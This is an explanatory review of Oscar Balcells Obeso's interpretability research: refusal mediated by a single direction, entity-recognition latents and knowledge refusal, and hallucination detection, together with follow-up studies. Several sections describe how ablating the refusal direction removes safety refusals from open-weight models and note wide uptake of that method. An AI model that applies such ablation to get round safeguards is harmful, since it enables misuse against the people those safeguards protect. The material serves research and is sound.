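# Oscar Balcells Obeso: career and research on refusal and hallucination in language models

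## Education, mentorship and collaborators

Oscar Balcells Obeso is a researcher in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Obeso's documented academic affiliation is with ETH Zürich, the Swiss technical university. The documented research consists of three co-written papers on how the language models behind chatbots refuse requests and hallucinate, which means producing fluent output that is false or unsupported.

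In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced a chat model's refusal of harmful requests to one feature of its internal state. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, and then at NeurIPS the same year. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues identified internal signals of whether a model recognizes a particular person, film, city or song. ICLR, another large conference, accepted the paper as an oral presentation for 2025. In 2025, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues introduced a detector that flags invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. MATS, the training program where Obeso worked on the detector, lists the paper without a venue. Neel Nanda supervised all three papers. He leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind,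 according to a profile on the funding site Manifund.

Obeso's name appears in two forms. It is "Oscar Obeso" on the title pages of the first two papers, but the bibliographic index ML Anthology lists the second under "Oscar Balcells Obeso". Both forms refer to the same person, since Ferrando and colleagues' paper has the short form under its title and the long form in its own bibliography. A search for one form can miss work listed under the other.

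### The route into interpretability

Obeso's earliest known work in the field dates from 2023 and came out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), then based in Berkeley. Obeso worked there with Andy Arditi, and Nina Rimsky, who appears in later author lists as Nina Panickssery, mentored them. In *Refusal mechanisms*, the pair looked for the parts of Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, that produce refusals. They found a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, that could make the model refuse harmless requests when "patched", meaning that their outputs were replaced with outputs from a different run of the model. The work was posted on the forum LessWrong on December 8, 2023, under the account name andyrdt. Arditi and Obeso presented it as a first step, well short of a full account.

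The refusal project then moved into MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. Each cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, and selected scholars can continue for another six to twelve months in London. It is hard to establish when Obeso joined. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post from April 2024, attributes the work to Nanda's stream in the Winter 2023–24 cohort. On its own, this would place Obeso in that cohort.

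In the full paper two months later, Arditi and colleagues explain more exactly that Arditi and Obeso began the project in SPAR, and that Arditi and Aaquib Syed, a coauthor at the University of Maryland, continued it in MATS. The MATS page for the paper lists only Arditi and Syed as fellows. So the project belonged to Nanda's winter stream, and Obeso worked on it, but these more specific records do not identify Obeso as a fellow in that cohort.

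Obeso's own place in the program is clear from the second paper on. Ferrando and colleagues did that research as part of MATS, partly with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supported the refusal work. In a later proposal on Manifund, Obeso and Javier Ferrando wrote that the fund gave them a four-month grant for the MATS extension in September 2024, and described themselves as MATS 2025 scholars. An extension comes after the main program, so a September 2024 grant for one is hard to reconcile with a 2025 start. The label may refer to the extension itself. MATS now lists Obeso as an alumnus on its page for Obeso and colleagues, again without a cohort.

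That proposal is also the best evidence on Obeso's education. It describes Obeso as a master's student at ETH Zürich, which fits the student address on the refusal paper. The degree's subject, its dates and whether Obeso has finished it are undocumented, as are any earlier degree and what led Obeso to SPAR. Obeso's present role is also undocumented, but that isn't evidence that Obeso has left research.

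The proposal asked for a fairly small sum, mainly for computing on the hallucination detector, and included $1,200 to reimburse Obeso and Ferrando for research costs they had already paid. Nanda backed it as a regrantor, distributing money from other donors. In a comment on Manifund, Nanda praised the pair's earlier paper and argued that there was still little research on hallucination in long answers. Nanda also disclosed a conflict of interest, as the project's "very hands off" supervisor and a likely coauthor.

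Obeso's public code covers a little more ground than the papers. In April 2025 the account on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, held three things:

- a demo of Morph Prover, a theorem-proving model from the company Morph Labs, which by then returned an error;
- a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, that is, a network that breaks a model's internal numbers into a few parts drawn from a large learned dictionary;
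- a dataset of about 4,400 entries under the title "generations".

The demo is not evidence that Obeso helped build Morph Prover. In mid-2024, his GitHub account included redmedic, an archived JavaScript app for working with a blockchain. It later hosted the hallucination detector's code, which had 289 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) when SourcePulse listed it. The code for the entity paper is on Ferrando's account.

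### Who did what

Arditi has the longest record of work with Obeso, from SPAR through to the 2025 paper. According to the contribution statement in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi first found and checked that removing a single direction stops a model from refusing, and devised the way to make the change permanent in the model's weights. Obeso and Arditi implemented and ran all the experiments in the post. Syed ran early tests of different interventions, and Arditi did most of the writing.

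Obeso was the sole author of that post's section on visualizing the model's internal state. The section uses principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. Harmful and harmless instructions separated along the first of these directions. After a certain layer, that direction coincided with the difference between the two groups' averages, which the team had used to derive its refusal direction.

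Nanda, who ran the stream, supervised the refusal work with Wes Gurnee, then at MIT. Both gave feedback throughout and edited the post. Gurnee was less involved in the later entity paper, but Ferrando and colleagues thank Gurnee for early discussions that helped shape it. The refusal paper's other coauthors included Daniel Paleka, who, like Obeso, was at ETH Zürich, and Rimsky, by then at the AI company Anthropic.

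Ferrando came to MATS with a longer publication record than Obeso's. Ferrando's biography on Manifund lists a research engineer post at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, more than ten first-author papers on language processing, and internships at Meta, Apple and Amazon. Ferrando and Obeso are listed first on the entity paper as equal contributors, followed by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda. The equal-contribution note does not list each person's tasks, so no particular experiment in the paper can safely be credited to Obeso.

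Obeso led the 2025 detector project, built the datasets, designed and implemented the main experimental framework, ran most of the experiments and helped write the paper. Arditi, by then supported by the Anthropic Fellows Program, led the writing and worked on a training penalty that keeps the detector from changing how the model writes. Ferrando tried out early ways of labeling invented items in text, helped create the final dataset and implemented some of the methods the detector was compared with. Joshua Freeman helped search for ways to detect entities and contributed to an earlier draft. Cameron Holmes managed the project and advised on its direction, and Nanda was the primary supervisor.

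### Activations, directions and probes

All three papers rest on a few ideas about how language models store information, which film reviews can illustrate. Suppose a model is given two reviews of the same film: "I would happily sit through it again" and "I checked my watch every ten minutes". Neither contains the word "good" or "bad", but a capable model can still identify the positive one, so its internal state must differ between the two.

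A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, a few thousand of them in models of the size that Obeso and coauthors studied. This list is the token's activation, and the residual stream is the list as it is updated from layer to layer. At the start, the list reflects little more than the token itself. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, and later layers can use that result unless something cancels it. Some components also draw on earlier tokens, so the activation for the last word of a review can carry information about the whole review. After the final layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

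An activation is also a point in space, with one coordinate for each number in the list. A direction is a vector in that space, and how far an activation extends along it can encode a property of the text. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that models store many properties this way. Ferrando and colleagues mention sentiment, the property at issue in film reviews, as one example from earlier research.

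To find a sentiment direction, a researcher can run the model on a hundred positive and a hundred negative reviews, record the activation at the last token of each review at a middle layer, and subtract one group's average from the other's. This largely cancels whatever the groups have in common, such as being in English and about films. The result is mostly sentiment, but it will also partly reflect length if the positive reviews happen to be longer, so the label on a direction is always the researcher's interpretation.

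In a toy model, each activation has two numbers. The positive reviews average (3, 1) and the negative ones average (−1, 1). The difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the direction *d* = (1, 0). A new review has the activation *x* = (2, 5). Its position along *d* is the dot product *x · d* = 2, which is closer to the positive average of 3 than to the negative average of −1.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations to see how its behavior changes:

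*x*_new = *x* + α*d*

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. With α = −4, the activation (2, 5) becomes (−2, 5), which flips its sentiment and leaves the other coordinate unchanged. If the model now continues a positive review in a negative tone, the direction has a causal influence on what it writes. A careful experimenter also tries a random vector of the same length instead, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. The opposite test erases the direction by subtracting the activation's component along it, (*x · d*)*d*, which here leaves (0, 5). If the property matters to the output, the model should lose some ability to act on it.

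A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activation without changing the model. It computes a weighted sum of the activation, *w · x + b*, and converts the total into a probability. The weights *w* and offset *b* are learned from labeled examples. In the toy case, the weights (1, 0) and an offset of −1 put the boundary halfway between the two averages. The new review scores 2 − 1 = 1, which the logistic function, the usual conversion, turns into a probability of about 73% that the review is positive. The weights also form a direction, but it may differ from the one found by subtracting the averages, because training picks the weights that best separate the labels.

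Probes take little compute because the model has already computed the activations and the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Nanda said he had become "a big convert" to them and called them simple and boring but effective. Their weakness is that a successful probe proves only that the information is present. A probe might learn to detect whether a review mentions the lead actor, even if that fact has no bearing on what the model writes next. This may not matter for a detector if its warnings are accurate, but it matters a great deal for explaining why a model behaves as it does, so the refusal paper relies on adding and erasing directions.

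## Refusal as a direction inside chat models, 2023 to 2024

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by showing them many such requests paired with suitable refusals. The models then also refuse harmful requests that were not among the examples. Declining a request because it is harmful is called safety refusal. Writing a phishing email and building a bomb are very different tasks, so training could have produced a separate rule for each kind of request. Arditi and Obeso wanted to know whether it had produced something simpler, a single internal signal that all harmful requests trigger.

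### From attention heads to a feature

The December 2023 experiments in *Refusal mechanisms* used 32 instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a pie", half with a harmless object and half with a dangerous one. Only the object changed, so phrasing could not explain a difference in Llama 2's internal state. Arditi and Obeso copied the outputs of six attention heads from a run on a dangerous object into runs on harmless ones, and doubled their strength. The model then refused to explain how to make a quilt, saying it might be for a drug lord, and objected to making a teddy bear "or any other living being".

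Llama 2's refusals were absurd but stayed on the topic of the quilt, so Arditi and Obeso inferred that the model represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful. They guessed that it first represents the task, then computes a "harmfulness feature" from it, and refuses if that feature is active.

The six heads could cause a refusal, but the model could also refuse without them. The team then looked for the whole circuit, the chain of components that turns a harmful request into a refusal. According to the April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they found a rough outline of one but learned little from it. They then stopped asking which components mattered and looked for a feature, a property expressed in the model's activations regardless of which components produced it. A footnote in the preview suggests that the circuit search stalled because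 fine-tuning, the later stage of training that instills refusal, seems mostly to adjust mechanisms the model already has, so there may be no separate refusal circuit to find.

### The causal claim

In the full paper of June 2024, Arditi and colleagues claim that one direction per model mediates refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The team found each model's direction by the subtraction method described above, using harmful and harmless instructions in place of good and bad film reviews.

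"Mediates" means that a harmful request causes a refusal by moving the activation along this direction, which makes later layers produce the refusal. If that is right, moving the activation along the direction artificially should make a model refuse a harmless request, and a model that cannot express the direction should have trouble refusing at all.

A correlation would be much weaker evidence than steering. The team drew its harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, which may differ in style as well as in harm. A direction that separates them might partly track style, and the model might not use it. Steering shows whether the model uses the direction, provided the push is not so large that it simply disturbs the model. In the preview, the researchers guarded against this by matching the push to the direction's average strength on real harmful requests.

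When Arditi and colleagues steered the models on 100 ordinary instructions, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, called advice on the benefits of yoga potentially harmful. In the preview, the same model had refused to list five machine learning books on the grounds that this would be unethical.

In the preview, the team called this result unsurprising. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues had already raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in another model, Vicuna 13B, by adding a harmfulness direction. After a discussion in the comments, the team added a section distinguishing its contribution from earlier work. The converse result, which Zou and colleagues had not reported, added to existing evidence that refusal training in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is brittle and cheap to undo.

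### How much of "single" survives

Passing both tests shows that a direction controls refusal, but it does not rule out other directions that also control it. Even if removing one direction stops a model from refusing, removing a different one might have had the same effect.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went looking for the other wires. They used optimization to search for directions with the desired effects on refusal, where the 2024 team had subtracted averages, and they found whole regions of them. In two dimensions such a region consists of every vector

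*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ not negative and not both zero,

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are perpendicular directions that each control refusal. This is a cone, and every vector inside it controls refusal too. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. Erasing *b*₁ at an early layer changes what later layers compute, which can weaken *b*₂ there. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen, so they set a stricter condition that erasing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that approximately met it, though the effects shrank as they looked for more. They caution that all the searches aimed at the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

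The title of the 2024 paper is too strong if taken literally. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to a looser reading. They derived directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of hateful requests, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond a chatbot's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect. On a test set where Gemma at first refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless prompts, steering along each direction raised both refusal rates above 90%.

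What varied was the wording of the refusals. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others brought moral judgments or legal warnings. Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of SAE latents common to many kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of specialized ones. (To pick out the latents, they adapted a method from Ferrando and Obeso's entity paper.)

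Their conclusion that the directions act as one shared control needs some qualification. With refusals above 90%, the directions had little room to differ, although the pattern was broadly similar at lower strengths. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception in Qwen 7B, where refusals of both kinds of prompt stayed at about 50%.

In the chat models tested, one well-chosen direction is enough to make a model refuse across many subjects, and different kinds of refusal share much of the same mechanism. But the evidence does not support the stronger claims that this direction is unique or that it captures everything about how a model refuses.

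*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, November 2026) supports the surviving part of the claim with a different method. The researchers appended a word such as "bomb" to a prompt, appended a neutral word such as "garden" to the same prompt, and recorded the difference in the activation just before the model's answer. They averaged these differences over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words to get one direction per model. In all eight models they tested, pushing the activations along this direction raised refusals, pushing the opposite way lowered them, and larger pushes had larger effects. The largest upward push in the main test raised refusals by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, while pushes of the same size in random directions changed them by at most 2 points.

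Zhang and colleagues then used the direction to rank 71,583 words by how far each one moved Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest. One version of the ranking was based on harmless prompts. Adding its ten highest-ranked words to other harmless prompts, which the model otherwise almost never refused, raised refusals by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. The rankings differ between models, and within one model they depend on the prompts used. "Bomb" was at the 97th percentile in one Qwen ranking and at the 70th in another.

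### Refusal or harm

In 2023, Arditi and Obeso described a harmfulness feature. By April 2024 the team was more careful. In the preview, they used "refusal directions" only as a convenient name for their vectors and acknowledged that these might represent harm, danger or something people have no name for.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations. Chat software wraps a user's message in a template, which adds a few tokens after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the instruction's last token and the template's last token, looking especially at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the instruction's last token, the activations for these mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful,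 while at the template's last token they grouped by whether the model refused.

That evidence is only a correlation, and the model might have misjudged the requests it got wrong. So Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm and to answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Models usually begin with "Certainly" when they comply, but here it meant that the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Without the extra question, steering along either direction makes a model refuse.

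This is good evidence that the 2024 direction is closer to a decision to refuse than to a judgment of harm, especially because the 2024 team read most models' activations at the end of the template. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation in five model families. As a defense, it proposes training the two directions to move together, so that a model that detects harm is more likely to refuse.

The separation also bears on two questions acknowledged as open in the preview: how a model computes the direction from harmful text, and how it turns the direction into a written refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the first for a proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It presents evidence that the model forms a general "harmful requests" feature during fine-tuning from features for particular kinds of harm that it learned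 earlier.

The 2024 direction was built from separate datasets. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, rebuilt it from matched pairs, such as a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and one on drafting a weekly meal plan. In Qwen3-4B, the new direction influenced refusals more than one built from separate datasets. It also overlapped slightly (similarity 0.19) with a direction for knowledge refusal, in which a model declines because it lacks the information.

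### Newer models and other languages

The preview left open whether its finding would hold for larger models or for models trained by other methods. The biggest change since then has been the spread of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. An ordinary chat model has to settle on a refusal before its first word, so the end of the prompt is the natural place to look for the decision. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models and found that the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses. In models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, small differences in the opening sentence of the chain of thought could determine whether the model refused. Steering with directions still works in at least one reasoning model, since Itai and colleagues got nearly the same results from Qwen3-4B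 with its reasoning on and off. But a reading taken at the end of the prompt may come too early to predict whether a reasoning model will refuse.

Earlier work had found that a refusal direction derived in one language carried over to others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that this depends on the source language. Directions transfer well from languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably, but not from those in which it seldom refuses. This makes sense if safety training builds up the direction, because there is then little to extract by subtraction in languages where the training has had little effect.

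### The case for publishing

The team knew that its work could help people remove the safeguards from open models. It argued in the preview that people could already do this, because others had shown that a little extra training on malicious examples undoes refusal, and versions of these models without safety training were public. On that view, publication added no new risk, and it might help developers decide whether to release the weights of more powerful models.

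In a later review under the preview, Nanda (evidently the reviewer) concedes that part of this reasoning was wrong. He had assumed that anyone who wanted an unrestricted model would retrain one, but the new method was easier and cheaper, and there was "real demand" for it. He counts about 5,000 models on Hugging Face labeled as products of an adapted version, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads each. He still thinks that unrestricted open models would have been available either way and that the paper mainly affected research, by drawing many people into interpretability.

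The download figures don't settle whether that is right, since they don't show what people did with the models or how many would have found another way around the safeguards. But they weaken the preview's argument that, because a way around a safeguard already existed, an easier one would make no difference. For developers deciding whether to release weights, how hard a safeguard is to remove matters as well as whether it can be removed.

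## How models register whether they know an entity, 2024 to 2025

Chat models also refuse harmless questions. When asked about an obscure basketball player, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sometimes replies that it has no access to that information and sometimes invents an answer. Ferrando and colleagues call the first response knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from the safety refusal in the earlier paper. They looked for what leads the model to give one response or the other. They propose that by the end of a name, the model already represents whether it can recall facts about the named entity, and that this signal affects whether it refuses.

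### Splitting activations into latents

Subtracting averages, the refusal paper's method, gives one direction for a contrast that the researcher picks in advance. An SAE provides a large dictionary of directions, learned without labels, which researchers can then search. It approximates an activation *x* as a weighted sum:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ + *b*

Each direction *d*ⱼ belongs to one latent, *a*ⱼ is how active that latent is, and *b* is a fixed offset. To get *a*ⱼ, the SAE computes a weighted sum of the activation, much as a linear probe does, and replaces the result with zero if it falls below a learned threshold. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has numbers, but only a few latents are active on any one token. Training enforces this by minimizing

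‖*x* − SAE(*x*)‖² + λ × (number of active latents),

where SAE(*x*) is the weighted sum above. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the balance.

A toy dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset. The activation (3, 4) is three times the first direction plus four times the second, but it is also five times the third. The penalty is lower for the third direction alone because that uses only one latent. Researchers hope that latents found this way match properties a person would recognize, and they check by reading the texts on which a latent is active.

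Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda both worked on the collection. Raising latent j's value by α is the same as adding α*d*ⱼ to the activation, so the direction *d*ⱼ can be used to steer the model.

### The search

The team used Wikidata, a public database, to collect facts about 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had the base model, which was trained only to predict text, complete sentences about these facts, such as one that stops just before the name of the director of *12 Angry Men*. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

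The team acknowledges that these labels are noisy. A model can correctly guess the genre of an unfamiliar song, or fail on the particular facts asked about a film it knows. This noise is a limited problem for finding latents, since random mislabeling mostly shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

The team then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name and gave every latent two separation scores:

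*s*(unknown) = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

*s*(known) = the same difference the other way round

Suppose a latent is active on 600 of 1,000 unknown players and 100 of 1,000 known ones. For players, its unknown score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and its known score is −0.50. A perfect latent would score 1. The next table compares two latents across all four types, also using invented numbers.

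| Unknown score | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latent B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Latent A has the higher average score, 0.625 against 0.475, but it is nearly useless for cities. It might respond to something narrower than unfamiliarity, such as odd personal names and titles. Ferrando and colleagues wanted a signal for unfamiliar entities in general, so they ranked latents by their worst score, which puts B first. They also dropped any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

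In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about the ninth of 26 layers and then leveled off. The top-ranked known latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the top-ranked unknown latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a check, the team tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown latent was active on 53% of them and the known latent on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, the unknown latent was active more often than the known latent in all three models, although some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway. But in both Gemma models the unknown latent missed nearly half the songs, so it is far from a reliable detector.

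Predictability alone also can't account for the latents, although the words in a famous title are easy to predict from one another. On a large sample of web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the current token never exceeded 0.07 in any of the three models.

### From recognition to refusal

Next, the team put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and steered it at the last token of the entity's name and at the template tokens after the question. Steering with the unknown latent raised refusals from a minority of answers to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known latent lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it declined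 to discuss without steering. Erasing the unknown latent's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced knowledge refusals.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the known-entity latent did not lower refusals.

The SAEs learned these latents from the base model, before the fine-tuning that teaches a chat model to say it doesn't know. The latents still affect refusal in the chat model, which suggests that the base model could already recognize entities and that fine-tuning connected this recognition to refusal rather than building a new detector for unfamiliar names. Developers who want a model to admit ignorance more often might then only need to strengthen that connection.

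Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the latents affect fact retrieval. In Gemma 2 2B, early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the end of the prompt. Given Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". They attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown latent reduced their attention even to a known name, and steering with the known latent increased it. The known latent raised attention significantly more than all ten random latents tested in each Gemma model, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown latent lowered it more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked unknown latent did better.

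The team describes this as a possible form of self-knowledge, but cautions that it may be limited to recalling facts. It doesn't make the model good at describing its own knowledge. When asked directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma favored "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted that answer only a little.

### Uncertainty about an answer

A model can recognize a name and still answer wrongly, so the last experiment excluded refusals and compared correct answers with wrong ones. The team used the chat version of an older model, the first-generation Gemma 2B, and read its activations at a template token just before the answer. They ranked latents by how much their average activity differed between right and wrong answers, again using each latent's worst result across entity types. They left out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about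 them.

The best latent predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73, meaning that it scored a random wrong answer above a random correct one 73% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. In ordinary text, the same latent is active on passages about undisclosed or unsettled matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. "Uncertainty" is therefore a reasonable label, but using the latent to detect errors would miss many of them or raise many false alarms.

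### How much the model relies on the latents

The refusal experiments steered Gemma with very large vectors, about twice the length of the activation itself, using a steering coefficient (α) of 400 to 550. Steering this strong may trigger processes that the latent doesn't normally influence. Without steering, Gemma said that Leo Barnhorst, an unknown player, was born in Berlin. With α between 200 and 400 it declined to answer, at 500 it called him a soccer player, and from 700 up its replies began to break down.

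Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same two latents. They confirmed that the latents separate known from unknown entities, with AUCs of 0.87 for the known latent and 0.75 for the unknown one. They also reproduced the strong steering effect on 400 questions, but found it smaller than first reported. Ferrando and colleagues had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and by that method 92% of the steered replies were refusals. When a language model instead judged whether each reply contained a real answer, the figure was 79%, up from 33% without steering. Some replies presumably include a refusal phrase and then answer anyway.

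The more serious finding is that the published steering pushes the unknown latent far above its natural range, to a raw value of about 118. On unknown entities, the value is normally about 5 and never exceeded 32 in the main test. When Che and Li set it to 15.5, a high but natural value, at the last token of the name, refusals went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Setting it to 118 at that token alone raised refusals to 49%. The published method raises them much more, so a good part of the original effect seems to come from also steering the tokens after the name.

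They then swapped the latents' values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Giving the question about a known entity the unknown latent's value from its matched question reproduced about 12% of the normal difference in refusals, which was also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test can detect real effects, since it showed a rise of 29 percentage points in refusals when they used the 2024 team's subtraction method to find a refusal direction and set it to a natural value.

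Recognition may still play a part in refusal, since a model may spread the same information over many latents. In another experiment, Che and Li asked about things by a common name or a rare alias, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Answers were 11 points more accurate with the common name. Copying the whole activation at the name's last token from one prompt to the other recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known latent's value recovered none. The useful information is therefore at the token where Ferrando and colleagues looked, but the latent they singled out carries little of it. Their claim that the latents can control refusal holds up for large interventions, but their stronger claim, that these particular latents are a crucial part of the mechanism that makes Gemma refuse, is not well supported.

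Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. Adding the direction between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less and invent more. Names like Norlandia are easy to spot, so the perfect score is weak evidence about harder cases, but the failure to steer fits Che and Li's results.

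*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the latents as a core component of a method for removing chosen knowledge from a model.

### Refusing by default

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and presented it as support for the entity paper. In their account, a group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activation, while features for known entities suppress it. So Claude answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but apologizes when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers boosted the known-entity features, Claude assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport.

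This account also explains one kind of hallucination. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though Claude didn't have the fact. Inhibiting those features eventually made Claude decline.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their explanation is incomplete. Their interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. The agreement between the two papers is encouraging because they used different models and methods, but both have the weakness that Che and Li exposed.

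Other models may not refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. It refused 147, all about matters after its knowledge cutoff, but answered obscure questions about earlier matters, even those it got wrong. Among 32,768 SAE latents, Kazei found one that marks the opening of a refusal and none that marks a made-up answer. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default, unlike Claude and Gemma 2, which refuse by default.

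The contrast with Claude is plausible, but Gemma 2 2B should probably not be grouped with Claude, since it answered about two-thirds of the questions about unknown entities without any steering in Che and Li's tests. Kazei also groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because it refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, but this is evidence more about its behavior than its internal mechanism.

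Kazei's steering results are also relevant to counting refusals. Steering Qwen toward refusal made nearly all of its wrong answers open with words like "As of", but only about 30% ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the opening words alone had about the same effect.

The best evidence that recognition and refusal are separate comes from Brzezinka (2026), *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, which studied real and invented Polish people and places. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe distinguished real from invented entities with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 before the model wrote anything. Yet three of the four models never refused in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Google's Gemma 4 12B, did refuse, and Brzezinka changed how often by pushing its activations along a direction for familiarity. Pushing toward "unfamiliar"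 raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing toward "familiar" lowered refusals about unknown and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent false biographies instead. These pushes were roughly 39% and 13% of the activation's length, far smaller than those in the 2024 paper, though Brzezinka applied them at every token and tested them on the same athletes used to find the direction.

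## Detecting invented names, dates and citations during generation, 2025 to 2026

The research on entity recognition mostly concerned names in users' questions. In a long answer, the model supplies most of the names itself, along with dates, figures and references, and an invented sentence can follow an accurate one. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to flag these invented details while the model is still writing.

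### From claims to entities

The usual way to check a long answer is to have a language model split it into claims and check each one against search results. This is thorough but slow, because one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and more model calls. A chat service could hardly do it before showing each line to a user.

Claims are also hard to label token by token. A claim may not be complete until the sentence ends, and checking tools reword claims as they extract them, so the verdicts no longer match particular tokens. A name or date is a specific run of tokens, so a detector can score it as soon as it appears. Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues had already published entity-level labels for 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, but Obeso and colleagues needed far more labels, on text from the models they wanted to monitor.

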